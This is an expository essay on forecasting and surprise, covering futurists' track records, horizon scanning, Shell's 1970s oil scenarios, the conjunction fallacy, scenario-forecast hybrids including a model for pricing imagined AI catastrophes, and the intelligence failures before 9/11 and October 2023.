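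The success rate depends heavily on how the grader treats unclear cases. If 40 of 100 predictions are right, 45 wrong and 15 unclear, a strict grader would report a success rate of 40% and a lenient one 55%. In 1964 Clarke said that brain surgeons in Edinburgh might "one day" operate on patients in New Zealand, a prediction that can never be proved wrong because it has no deadline. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg by remote control. A lenient grader might count that as a success, while a strict one could wait for brain surgery.

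The choice of writers also affects the result. People still read these three, and Clarke is known partly for a successful idea, his 1945 proposal for communication satellites. The programmer Dan Luu scored a different group of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found that most were right much less often.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which Gordon and Helmer list in their bibliography, Clarke described two kinds of forecasting mistake. In a *failure of nerve*, the forecaster has the relevant facts but won't accept where they lead. Clarke's examples include the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued shortly before the Wright brothers flew that practical flying machines were impossible. In a *failure of imagination*, the forecaster reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital one not yet discovered. For example, the philosopher Auguste Comte declared in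 1835 that people could never learn what the stars were made of, but within about 25 years scientists were working it out from the stars' light. Clarke also put Rutherford's doubts about atomic energy in this group.

Failures of nerve lead to underrated events. Failures of imagination are closer to unimagined events, but the forecaster has often failed to imagine the means rather than the event itself. For example, Wells had described atomic bombs, and people had wondered what stars were made of.

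Both of Clarke's mistakes were to rule out too much. Kahn and Wiener mostly made the opposite mistake, as did the space panel. Clarke's book also lists inventions and discoveries that came as a surprise, such as X-rays, and others that people had long expected. The expected ones include aircraft and telephones, but also invisibility, immortality and teleportation. People had imagined all of these for centuries, but that didn't help them tell which ones would arrive.

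### Searching for surprises

In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible damage to the environment, though they could probably have foreseen the issue if they had been looking. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) explain in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that this oversight led Bill Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, to start an annual *horizon scan*, a systematic search for early signs of new threats and opportunities.

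The scan adapts the Delphi method. About 25 conservation experts each submit two to five issues that are little known, plausible and potentially important. Everyone scores the issues anonymously to produce a shortlist of about 30. Two or three people then investigate each one. They are usually not specialists in the subject, because the organizers hope non-specialists will have fewer preconceptions. The group meets to discuss the shortlist and scores it again in private, and the organizers publish the top 15. Wintle and colleagues report that participants tend to drift towards important issues that are already well known. Asking each person whether she has heard of an issue helps to prevent this.

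Sutherland and his colleagues reviewed the first scan, from 2009, ten years later. They looked at research on each topic, counted its mentions in scientific papers and the news, and scored how much its importance had changed. According to *Ten Years On*, five of the 15 topics had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile devices to collect environmental data. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

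Eleven out of 15 is a good record for topics chosen because few people knew about them. When the researchers surveyed 12 conservation organizations in 2010, more than three quarters of the respondents had not heard of microplastics. A few marine scientists had been writing about them for years, so the scan's contribution was to make them more widely known.

There is also reason for caution because the people who ran the scan helped to grade it. Publishing the list may have drawn attention to its topics, and attention was part of what the review measured. A useful comparison would be with the 15 or so issues that reached the shortlist but not the final list. If those became just as important over the next ten years, the second round of scoring added little.

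Wintle and colleagues also say that researchers still need to study the issues that scans missed. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* gives an example. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, an earlier South African scan, in 2020, had named diseases that spread from animals to people. But the scanners had not considered what a pandemic would do to conservation, for instance by keeping away the tourists whose money helps pay for wildlife reserves.

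The organizers could get some idea of how many issues the participants missed by borrowing the Good-Turing estimate and counting the issues that only one participant submitted. If nearly all the submissions were of this kind, another 25 experts would probably have raised many new ones. The estimate would not cover issues that nobody could yet have noticed.

Some futurists concentrate on *wild cards*, unlikely events that would have very large effects. John Petersen published a book of them, *Out of the Blue*, in 1997. Such lists are hard to score. If a list has a hundred independent wild cards, each with a 1% chance of happening within ten years, there is a 37% chance that none will happen in that time. A sensible list could therefore look like a failure after a decade.

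### Comparing the records

| Predictions | How far ahead | Share judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, 1890–1940 (Wise) | Varied | Under half |
| Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations (Albright) | Up to 33 years | Under half, but about 80% in computers and communications |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein (Leech) | Varied, often decades | A third to just under half |
| First conservation horizon scan (*Ten Years On*) | 10 years | 11 of 15, counting moderate effects |

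These figures don't show whether structured methods beat imagination. The horizon scan looked only ten years ahead, and a topic counted as a success if it became more important, which is an easier test than arriving by a particular date. The methods also overlapped. RAND's experts were imaginative enough to leave open the possibility of controlling gravity, and some of the science fiction writers had technical training.

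Comparisons within a single study are more trustworthy, because the same people graded all the forecasts in the same way. Forecasts about computing did better in two such studies, Albright's and that of Fye and colleagues. These results suggest that long-range forecasts do best where a strong trend continues, though a forecaster in 1967 could not be sure that chips would keep improving or that spending on space would stop growing.

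All the figures in the table measure how many of the predictions came true. Someone worried about surprises would also want to know how many of the important developments had been predicted. To find out, researchers would need a list of those developments from people who had not seen the forecasts. A historian listing the most important technologies of 1964 to 2000 would surely include the personal computer, and its absence from RAND's charts would count as a miss.

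## Shell's oil scenarios and later attempts to give scenarios probabilities

Herman Kahn's list of "very likely" innovations has aged badly, but he had more lasting influence by teaching companies to write scenarios. After leaving RAND in 1961, he founded the Hudson Institute, which sold RAND's methods to businesses. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell was an early client. In 1972 Shell's planners described a coming disruption in the oil supply, and in October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo. Consultants have cited the case ever since as a reason to imagine several futures instead of forecasting one.

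### How Shell came to write scenarios

From 1965 Shell planned six years ahead with a computerized system that, according to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, assumed business as usual. Ted Newland, a former air force pilot who had overseen Shell's operations in Nigeria, wanted to look much further ahead. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, describes Newland's study of the year 2000. Newland extrapolated oil demand to find out where the trend would have to break. He projected that by 2000 the world would need an extra 110 million barrels a day, and he doubted that the industry could supply it without provoking political conflict. The world actually used about 77 million barrels a day in total that year.

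His colleague Pierre Wack, whom Harvard Business Review (2013) describes as a former magazine editor with a bent for mysticism, first tried Kahn's approach at Shell's French company. He built four scenarios from two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market. In *Scenarios* (1985), Wack explains that the scenarios were little help to decision makers because they led only to obvious and conflicting strategies.

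He concluded that planners should first separate what was uncertain from what was *predetermined*, meaning the consequences of events that had already happened or almost certainly would. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people at the foot of the Himalayas can expect high water within two days, and people in Benares within about a week.

Shell's planners tried to find out what was predetermined about oil by asking what each exporting country would want. Oil companies expected Saudi Arabia to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but its government could not usefully spend the income from that much oil and would do better to leave some of the oil in the ground. Indonesia needed the money but did not have the reserves. No exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue, yet demand was still rising fast. Wack concluded that a shortage and a steep rise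 in prices were predetermined, but that the date, the size of the rise and the reactions of governments remained uncertain.

A useful way to test a trend is to check whether it depends on people acting against their own interests. The growth in oil supply depended on a few governments continuing to do so, which someone looking only at past production could not have seen.

### Three miracles

In September 1972 the planners presented two families of scenarios to Shell's senior managers. In the A family, a disruption came around 1975, when a price agreement with the exporters was due for renegotiation, and the stories differed in how governments and companies responded. In the B family, there was somehow enough oil. The planners thought the B stories unlikely and wrote them to show managers their own assumptions.

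One of the B stories, "three miracles", needed enormous new discoveries, exporters willing to pump whatever their customers wanted, and no wars or accidents while the industry had no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30% chance of yielding the necessary finds. Wack doesn't give a figure for all the regions together, but if there were five and their chances were independent, it would be

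$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024,$$

or about 1 in 400. If good luck in one region made it more likely in the others, the chance would be higher, though never above 30%.

The presentation interested managers, but Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on it. For 1973 the planners therefore dropped the B family and put the disruption, which they called "the rapids", into all their main scenarios. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, so that managers could work out how much they would regret preparing too early.

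### Did the scenarios help Shell?

In Wack's account, Shell's managers understood the crisis quickly because they had already worked through one like it. They had heard that oil demand would grow more slowly than the economy and that exporting countries would take over most of the company's concessions. Shell also gave its national companies more freedom to decide how to respond.

Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, is less impressed. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022), he goes back to the original documents. In January 1971 the planners could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. In January 1973 their most extreme scenario, "Energy Crisis", had it rising to $6.15. A year later the official price of Gulf oil was $11.65. Shell's planners had therefore underrated the oil shock. They expected prices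 to rise, but by less and, in the 1972 scenarios, later. That was still much better than assuming business as usual.

Jefferson says he had told Shell's chairman to expect $10 to $12. This would have been an excellent forecast, but he is recalling a private conversation half a century later, and hindsight bias may have affected his memory.

He also points out that the scenarios led Shell into an expensive mistake. The planners expected higher oil prices to favour coal and nuclear power, but even if the oil shortage was predetermined, it did not guarantee that nuclear power would succeed. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a new kind of reactor. It later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and sold its share back in 1981.

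The later record is mixed too. Jefferson had a hunch in 1976 that the Shah of Iran would fall, and says only one other member of the scenario team took it seriously. He blames Wack and Newland for paying too little attention to the danger of another oil shock, which came with the Iranian revolution of 1979. But a 1977 scenario book said that solar panels would get much cheaper yet have no major impact before the first decades of the 21st century, which was about right. And in 1981 Jefferson used a scenario called "Hard Times" to persuade Shell's refining planners not to expand, before oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s.

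Historians disagree about how much the scenarios changed the company. Bretton Fosbrook doubts that they affected Shell's strategy and thinks Wack and his admirers built up his reputation afterwards. Turnbull, who has read Wack's papers, agrees that the legend is inflated but says the papers show that the forecasts did influence Shell. He also reports that other oil companies were warning governments of shortages, so the shortages could be foreseen without Wack's method. Shell had its own reasons for spreading the warning. It hoped that if consumers saved energy, the exporters would be less able to dictate terms and less tempted to nationalize its oil.

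### Trials and case studies

One company's experience in one crisis can't settle whether scenarios improve decisions. *Scenario Planning in Organizations*, a handbook for practitioners, acknowledges that there are many anecdotes about scenarios and few rigorous studies.

In an experiment published in 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf gave about 250 management students a business case. Those who used scenario planning were less swayed by whether the case was worded in terms of gains or losses, and made decisions the researchers rated as better. But the case was an exercise, so nobody could check the decisions against real outcomes.

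In a 2015 study by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, freight transport planners judged possible long-term investments before and after working through a scenario. They liked an investment more if it did well in the scenario and less if it did badly. They also moved towards more flexible options, which would let them change their plans later. Flexibility is valuable when the future is uncertain, but the first result is a little worrying. If a scenario is only one possibility among many, reading it should not do much to change planners' minds about an investment, unless it includes something they had overlooked.

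Scenarios can also have no effect because leaders reject them. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, summarize a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where planners wrote three scenarios that allowed for private companies in space. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders rejected the scenarios, many because they thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. A private company flew NASA astronauts to the space station in 2020. The researchers credit the exercise with preparing the centre to work with such companies later, but the lead researcher had spent more than thirty years at NASA, and the centre might have accepted the companies anyway as they succeeded. Chermack and colleagues also describe a review of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies, most of which gave few details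 of how the scenarios had affected their strategy.

Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, argue that Shell itself had to learn this lesson. Senior leaders took more control of its later scenarios, which were perhaps less farsighted than the early ones but had far more effect.

### Why a detailed story seems more probable

Scenarios can also distort people's sense of what is likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two countries would suspend relations. The typical answer was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with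 an invasion.

That is impossible. If $A$ is the invasion and $B$ the suspension,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) \le P(B),$$

because every future with both events is also a future with a suspension. Judging a combination to be more probable than one of its parts is called the *conjunction fallacy*. The likely explanation is that the invasion supplied a reason. Relations might well break down if Soviet troops entered Poland, and the analysts seem to have been influenced by how likely that was, $P(B \mid A)$, without fully allowing for how unlikely the invasion was.

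Scenario writers add causes and details to make a story convincing, but each addition can only make the story less probable. A story with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, has an 11% chance of happening as told. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others have objected that people mistake a more detailed story for a more probable one far less often when the question is about frequencies, such as how many out of 100 people fit a description. This is a good reason to word questions carefully, but it is hard to apply to scenarios, which usually describe a single future with no obvious group of 100 to count.

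The political scientist Philip Tetlock found a related problem when he asked experts about the futures of Canada and Japan in the 1990s. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports that after the experts had considered detailed scenarios, their probabilities for outcomes that could not all happen often added up to well over 1. As support theory would predict, each possibility gained weight when the experts looked at it closely, and they didn't take enough away from the others. For example:

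| Outcome | Before the scenarios | After the scenarios | After scaling the total back to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No major change | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| One kind of break | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Another kind of break | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.00 |

(The numbers are invented.) Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 removes the contradiction, but the estimates are still distorted because the chance of no major change has dropped from 50% to 37% without anyone learning anything new about the country.

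The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many ideas and were usually the better forecasters. They could see how almost any story might come true, and since dramatic change was less common than the scenarios suggested, the exercise tended to make their forecasts worse. People shown the pruned fault trees made the opposite mistake, giving too little probability to causes they could not see. A scenario exercise may correct that neglect in someone who has thought of only one future, but overcorrect in someone who already had several in mind.

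### Plausible, not probable

Scenario planners reply that critics judge them by a goal they never had. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, teach that a good scenario is "plausible, not probable" and is meant to stretch the imagination. They start with the future that managers assume but have never written down, which they call the ghost scenario. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, interviews with senior managers produced a list of 15 shared assumptions. Challenging some of these assumptions led the company to a scenario in which climate change damaged the crops it depends on and countermeasures failed. The company had previously thought of climate change mainly as a matter of cutting its own emissions.

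People can discover an assumption without estimating a probability, but Fazer needs something like a probability to decide how much to spend on new suppliers. A precaution that costs $10 million and would prevent a $200 million loss pays for itself on average if the chance of the loss is above 5%. Calling the loss "plausible" doesn't show whether the chance is that high, because the word could mean 1% or 30%.

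Planners can avoid the calculation by looking for a strategy that works tolerably well in every scenario. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide which scenarios to include. Wack's team dropped "three miracles" because it was so improbable, and he called the A family the most likely outcome. In a talk published by the Boston Fed, a speaker presenting two later Shell scenarios said they were more probable than two others, and that he thought the cheerful one more likely because he was an optimist. If planners rely on probabilities anyway, it seems better to state them so that others can question them and check them later.

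### Clusters of short-range questions

Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose combining scenario planning with forecasting. Planners describe several distant futures, and forecasters then answer clusters of short-range questions whose answers would suggest which future is approaching. A question about the next six months is resolved soon enough for the forecasts to be scored.

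Suppose that in January 1973 an oil company is considering two scenarios, a supply squeeze within three years (0.4) and continued plenty (0.6). It chooses three questions about the next six months and estimates how likely a yes would be in each scenario:

| Question | Chance of yes if a squeeze is coming | Chance of yes if plenty continues |
|---|---|---|
| Will a Gulf exporter put a new limit on its output? | 0.6 | 0.2 |
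| Will US oil imports rise by more than a million barrels a day? | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Will an exporter take over a Western company's oilfields? | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A yes to the question about output limits is three times as likely if a squeeze is coming as if one is not, and a yes to either of the other questions is twice as likely. By Bayes' theorem, three yeses multiply the odds of a squeeze by 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, raising them from 2:3 to 8:1, a probability of 0.89. Three noes would lower the probability from 0.4 to 0.07.

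The company can revise its estimate before the six months are up. Its own figures imply a 36% chance of a new limit on output. If forecasters with good records put it at 60%, and the company trusts them, it should raise its probability of a squeeze from 40% to 50%.

The multiplication assumes that, within each scenario, the answer to one question doesn't affect the others. That is doubtful here, because a single change of mood among the exporters could lead to both a limit on output and a takeover, which would make the three yes answers weaker evidence than they look. The two scenarios also leave no room for a third covering all other outcomes. And none of the questions is about war between Israel and its neighbours, which set off the embargo.

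*A Better Crystal Ball* first appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, and the forecasting journal *Foresight* reprinted it with six commentaries. In their reply, *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) acknowledge that several of the commentators were sceptical about combining the methods under deep uncertainty. The objection goes back to Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. It is much weaker against the short-range questions, because forecasters can build up a record on those. It still applies to the link between the questions and the distant scenario, because the 0.6 and 0.2 in the table are judgements, and a company that plans for one oil crisis will never have enough cases to check them.

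### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

Researchers at RAND and the forecasting website Metaculus have turned the idea into a procedure for governments, which they call Integrated Strategic Forecasting. It has five steps:

1. The organizers agree with the people who will use the results on the topic, the period and the aims.
2. They write scenarios, then break each one down into the forces that would bring it about and the signals that would show those forces at work. They turn the signals into questions with clear answers, and keep the questions that would be most informative.
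3. They arrange the questions on a map that shows which signals and forces each one belongs to.
4. Forecasters answer the questions and give their reasons, which the organizers feed back into the scenarios. If an answer contradicts an important assumption, they reconsider the scenario.
5. They brief the policymakers and repeat the process in time with the organization's own planning.

Choosing informative questions matters because forecasters' time is limited. One way to measure a question's value is by how much its answer would improve the forecast of the scenario. In the oil example, a company that gives a squeeze a probability of 0.4 expects a Brier score of 0.24. Knowing whether an exporter had limited its output would reduce this to 0.20 on average, while knowing whether there had been a takeover would reduce it only to 0.22. A question with the same chance of a yes in both scenarios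 would leave it at 0.24.

Reconsidering in step 4 is a sensible addition because an answer that is surprising in every scenario suggests that the list of scenarios is incomplete, though it can't show what is missing.

### Dark speculation

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, are more directly concerned with unimagined events. Their subject is catastrophes involving advanced AI, for which insurers and regulators have little history to count. They divide possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those known to nobody. Writing stories moves events from the unknown group to the imagined group without waiting for them to happen. The procedure goes roughly like this:

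1. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that has never happened, ideally including the points at which somebody could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of underwriters, people who price insurance, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The writers combine the estimates, publish them with the story and begin another one.

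For each kind of catastrophe, let $\lambda$ be the average number of events a year and $\xi$ the average loss from each, so that the expected yearly loss is $\lambda\xi$. Carpenter and colleagues compare this process with an analyst who doesn't speculate and takes account of each imagined risk only with probability $\pi$. Relative to the speculators' estimate, her error is

$$\sum_k (\pi_k - 1)\,\lambda_k \xi_k,$$

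which is never positive, so she never expects a larger loss than they do. Suppose the underwriters think that a certain catastrophe would happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion. They expect it to cost $200 million a year on average. If $\pi$ is 0.25, the other analyst allows for $50 million and misses $150 million.

The analyst who doesn't speculate also underestimates how much losses vary. The variance of the yearly loss from one kind of catastrophe is $\lambda(\sigma^2 + \xi^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the cost of an event. If every event costs exactly $40 billion, the yearly loss has a standard deviation of about $2.8 billion, fourteen times its average. She would put it at only $1.4 billion. This may be the more dangerous error for an insurer, which has to stay solvent.

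In the model, speculation helps most in the early rounds, particularly if people who don't speculate start with a poor idea of the risks and improve slowly. The model also implies that the writers should continue as long as the expected benefit of another story, including any ideas for prevention, exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it. If there are always new catastrophes to imagine, they might never have a reason to stop.

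These results depend on the model measuring the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true risk. Suppose the underwriters estimate that the loss happens once in 50 years, when the true rate is once in 1,000. They expect to lose $800 million a year, the analyst who takes account of a quarter of that loss expects $200 million, and the right answer is $40 million. In the model she underestimates the risk by $600 million, although her estimate is much closer to the truth than theirs.

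Carpenter and colleagues consider that people may exaggerate catastrophes. They propose keeping the underwriters separate from the writers so that the underwriters can approach each story sceptically, and they show that this helps if the underwriters become more accurate as the stories become more extreme. That is a strong assumption. The story about Poland misled the analysts in Istanbul even though they had not written it.

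The model also assumes that nobody forgets a story, that rounds are independent and that, except in the case of exaggeration, errors about the size of losses average out to zero. Adding up the estimates makes sense only if the stories don't overlap, since otherwise the total counts some losses twice. The total also leaves out whatever is still unknown. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who speculate may become overconfident and underestimate how much that is.

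### How insurers cover causes they have not listed

Terrorism insurance already works partly in this way. The US Treasury runs a programme that shares very large terrorism losses with insurers, and it requires them to estimate what they would lose in a hypothetical attack of a kind that has never happened. The scenario specifies the place, the time and the extent of the damage. An insurer can make a reasonable estimate because it knows which buildings and workers it covers there. But the exercise mainly covers losses, not the frequency of such attacks, which is much harder to estimate.

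Insurers also sell protection against things they haven't imagined. A "named perils" policy pays only for the causes it lists, such as fire or theft. An "all risks" policy pays for any sudden damage it doesn't exclude, so its price has to include something for causes the insurer hasn't thought of. Insurers add some exclusions after losses they didn't expect. Before September 2001, most American commercial property policies covered terrorism without charging separately for it. Afterwards many insurers excluded it, until Congress created the Treasury's programme in 2002.

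In surveys of actuaries and underwriters around 1990, Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and colleagues found that insurers tend to charge more when they can't agree on a probability. Competition can instead push prices down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that critics have found insurers underpricing risks to win customers. A group of underwriters with no business to win might therefore give better estimates than a market would.

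Insurers can also reduce their losses from events they haven't imagined by limiting what each policy will pay. A company that has promised no more than $50 million on a factory can't lose more than that on the policy, whether the cause is a fire or something nobody has described. One cause could still destroy many factories at once. The company can reduce that risk without predicting the cause, but it needs to know how many of the factories are close together or depend on the same supplier.

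### Do combinations beat their parts?

There is very little evidence yet that any of these combinations works better than scenarios or forecasts alone. Integrated Strategic Forecasting's designers call it exploratory. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute tested a similar idea by interviewing AI experts to draw up short-range questions about long-range risks. The forecasters estimated that these questions were far more informative than popular questions on forecasting websites. This supports the claim that a structured search produces better questions, but it doesn't show that the answers led to more accurate beliefs about the distant future, and checking that will take decades.

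Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether dark speculation is useful is to try it. In a fair trial, all teams would have the same topic and the same number of hours. Some would write scenarios, some would make forecasts and some would do both. After a few years, the organizers could score the probabilities and count how many of the important developments each team had described. Teams doing both would have less time for each, so they could easily do worse on both measures.

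## The attacks of September 2001 and October 2023: dangers that had been imagined

On 11 September 2001, 19 men from the Islamist group al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. The official commission that investigated the attacks found failures of policy, capabilities, management and imagination. Its own evidence shows that quite a few people had imagined an attack of this kind, so the well-known phrase "failure of imagination" is a weak reason for governments to write more scenarios like Shell's.

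### What people had imagined by 2001

*Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, lists earlier signs that aircraft might be used as weapons. In 1994 Algerian militants hijacked an airliner, possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 a man arrested in the Philippines told police that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into the headquarters of the CIA. In 1998 US agencies heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, and that someone might fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city. They could not confirm either report.

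Officials had also rehearsed a similar attack. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but had no procedure for getting the president's orders on when to shoot, and the exercise ended without a clear answer. Planners at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but rejected it as too unrealistic. Clarke told the commission that his worry about aircraft came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence reports. In Clancy's *Debt of Honor* (1994), a pilot crashes a Boeing 747 into the US Capitol.

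The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) came closest to anticipating the attacks of September 2001. In August 1999 its intelligence office described a "suicide hijacking operation" as one of a few things al-Qaeda might try. It judged this unlikely because a suicide hijacking would give al-Qaeda no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. That was a sensible inference from earlier hijackings, but it meant that the FAA underestimated the likelihood of an attack it had imagined.

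Officials also underestimated the size of the danger. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001. A week before the attacks, when Clarke challenged the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, to imagine the day after a strike, even he wrote of hundreds of deaths rather than thousands.

The list looks more damning than it should, because the people who compiled it knew to search for aircraft. Clarke testified that there had been tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, and probably hundreds of thousands. A search for poisoned reservoirs or bombs on trains might have produced a list just as long.

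### Making imagination routine

The commission wanted government agencies to exercise imagination as a matter of routine, without relying on the odd official who read thrillers. It thought they already had a suitable method, which they had developed after Pearl Harbor and used mainly on the Soviet Union. It had four steps:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.
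3. Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.
4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least ones that would give an earlier warning.

The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never studied an attack using aircraft from al-Qaeda's side. If it had, the commission argued, analysts would soon have noticed that the plan needed someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. They could then have asked other agencies to watch for suspected extremists taking flying lessons. In July 2001 an FBI report from Arizona described that concern. In August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota, and the CIA's leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The briefing had no effect on the warnings the government issued, because nobody had worked out beforehand why an extremist learning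 to fly might matter.

This criticism is more useful than "failure of imagination", because people had thought of the attack but not of the preparations it would require. But the commission worked out its example already knowing that the weapon was aircraft. An analyst in 1999 would have had to pick aircraft from a long list of possible weapons. The agencies did apply this kind of analysis to al-Qaeda's interest in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but al-Qaeda used aircraft instead.

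### Noise, inevitable failure and precise warnings

A different explanation, which Roberta Wohlstetter gave for Pearl Harbor, is that the important signals, such as decoded Japanese cables, were hard to tell from the noise. The Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study* notes that people in national security came to call this "the Roberta Wohlstetter problem". If she was right, imagining more kinds of attack could make the problem worse, because more of the noise would look like a signal.

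The political scientist Richard Betts was gloomier, arguing in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that some intelligence failures are inevitable. Leaders often dismiss correct estimates, and the usual remedies, such as planning for the worst case or appointing a devil's advocate, create new problems as they solve old ones. If analysts always warn of the worst, for instance, their readers learn to ignore them. Israel partly mobilized its army in the spring of 1973 for a war that did not come, and was slower to mobilize that October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. A correct warning can also look wrong afterwards if the enemy sees the defenders preparing and calls off the attack.

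Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, thought scholars had spent too much time on intelligence failures. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he compared them with cases in which a warning worked. He found that success depended on precise information about the coming attack and officials willing to listen, rather than on more imagination or better analysis.

One of his successes is the Battle of Midway in June 1942. American codebreakers knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF" and suspected that this was Midway Island. They arranged for the base there to send an uncoded radio message that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards the Japanese radioed that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed his intelligence officers and had his aircraft carriers waiting.

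Comparing successes with failures is much better than studying failures alone, which can't show whether the same mistakes were present when things went well. Dahl had already collected unsuccessful plots against the United States for *The Plots that Failed* (2011). The comparison could still be biased, because the plotters whom police catch may be the careless ones, about whom precise information is easiest to get. Analysts also have to decide where to look for precise information, as the codebreakers at Midway did when they had to guess what AF meant before they could test the guess.

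### The arithmetic of warnings

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 leads, of which one concerns a real plot. It has a test that flags 90% of real plots and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test should flag the real plot with probability 0.9, along with about 100 harmless leads, which makes roughly 111 false alarms for every plot it catches. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a flagged lead is real is

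$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

An official who dismisses a flagged lead will therefore be right more than 99 times in 100, and will look negligent the other time.

The table compares this with three changes the agency could make. In the second row, the agency has imagined nine more kinds of attack and runs a separate test for each, with the same error rates and independent errors.

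| Method | Real plots caught, on average | False alarms | Chance that a flagged lead is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Ten tests, one for each kind of attack | 0.9 | 956 | 0.1% |
| A second, independent check on every flagged lead | 0.81 | 1 | 45% |
| One test that wrongly flags only 1 harmless lead in 10,000 | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |

The last two rows support Dahl. A trick like the one about Midway's water plant gives such strong evidence because hardly anything except the truth would have produced the reply. The second row shows the drawback of imagining more kinds of plot. The nine extra tests add false alarms, which make the real plot harder to find if it is of a kind the agency was already watching for. But without those tests, the agency would have no chance of catching a new kind of plot.

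Whether 100 false alarms are too many depends on what officials do about each one. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a study that goes back to Pearl Harbor, treats the decision to warn as a choice between warning now and waiting for more evidence. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage and a response would certainly prevent it, a lead with a 0.9% chance of being real justifies spending up to about $90 million. That would pay for a lot of detective work, but no government could close its airports a hundred times to stop one plot.

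Some defences work even if nobody detects the plot. One is a stronger cockpit door, which the commission listed among the changes that a serious study of suicide hijacking could have suggested. A locked door can also create a new danger. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Imagining more dangers seems most worthwhile when it leads to a defence that doesn't depend on detecting the plot, or to a warning sign that is very rare among innocent people.

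### Israel and the "Jericho Wall" plan

On 7 October 2023, thousands of fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, broke into southern Israel. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. When the Israeli army released the results of its inquiry into the attack, a military official told reporters, "We did not even imagine such a scenario" (Sasipornkarn, 2025, *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*).

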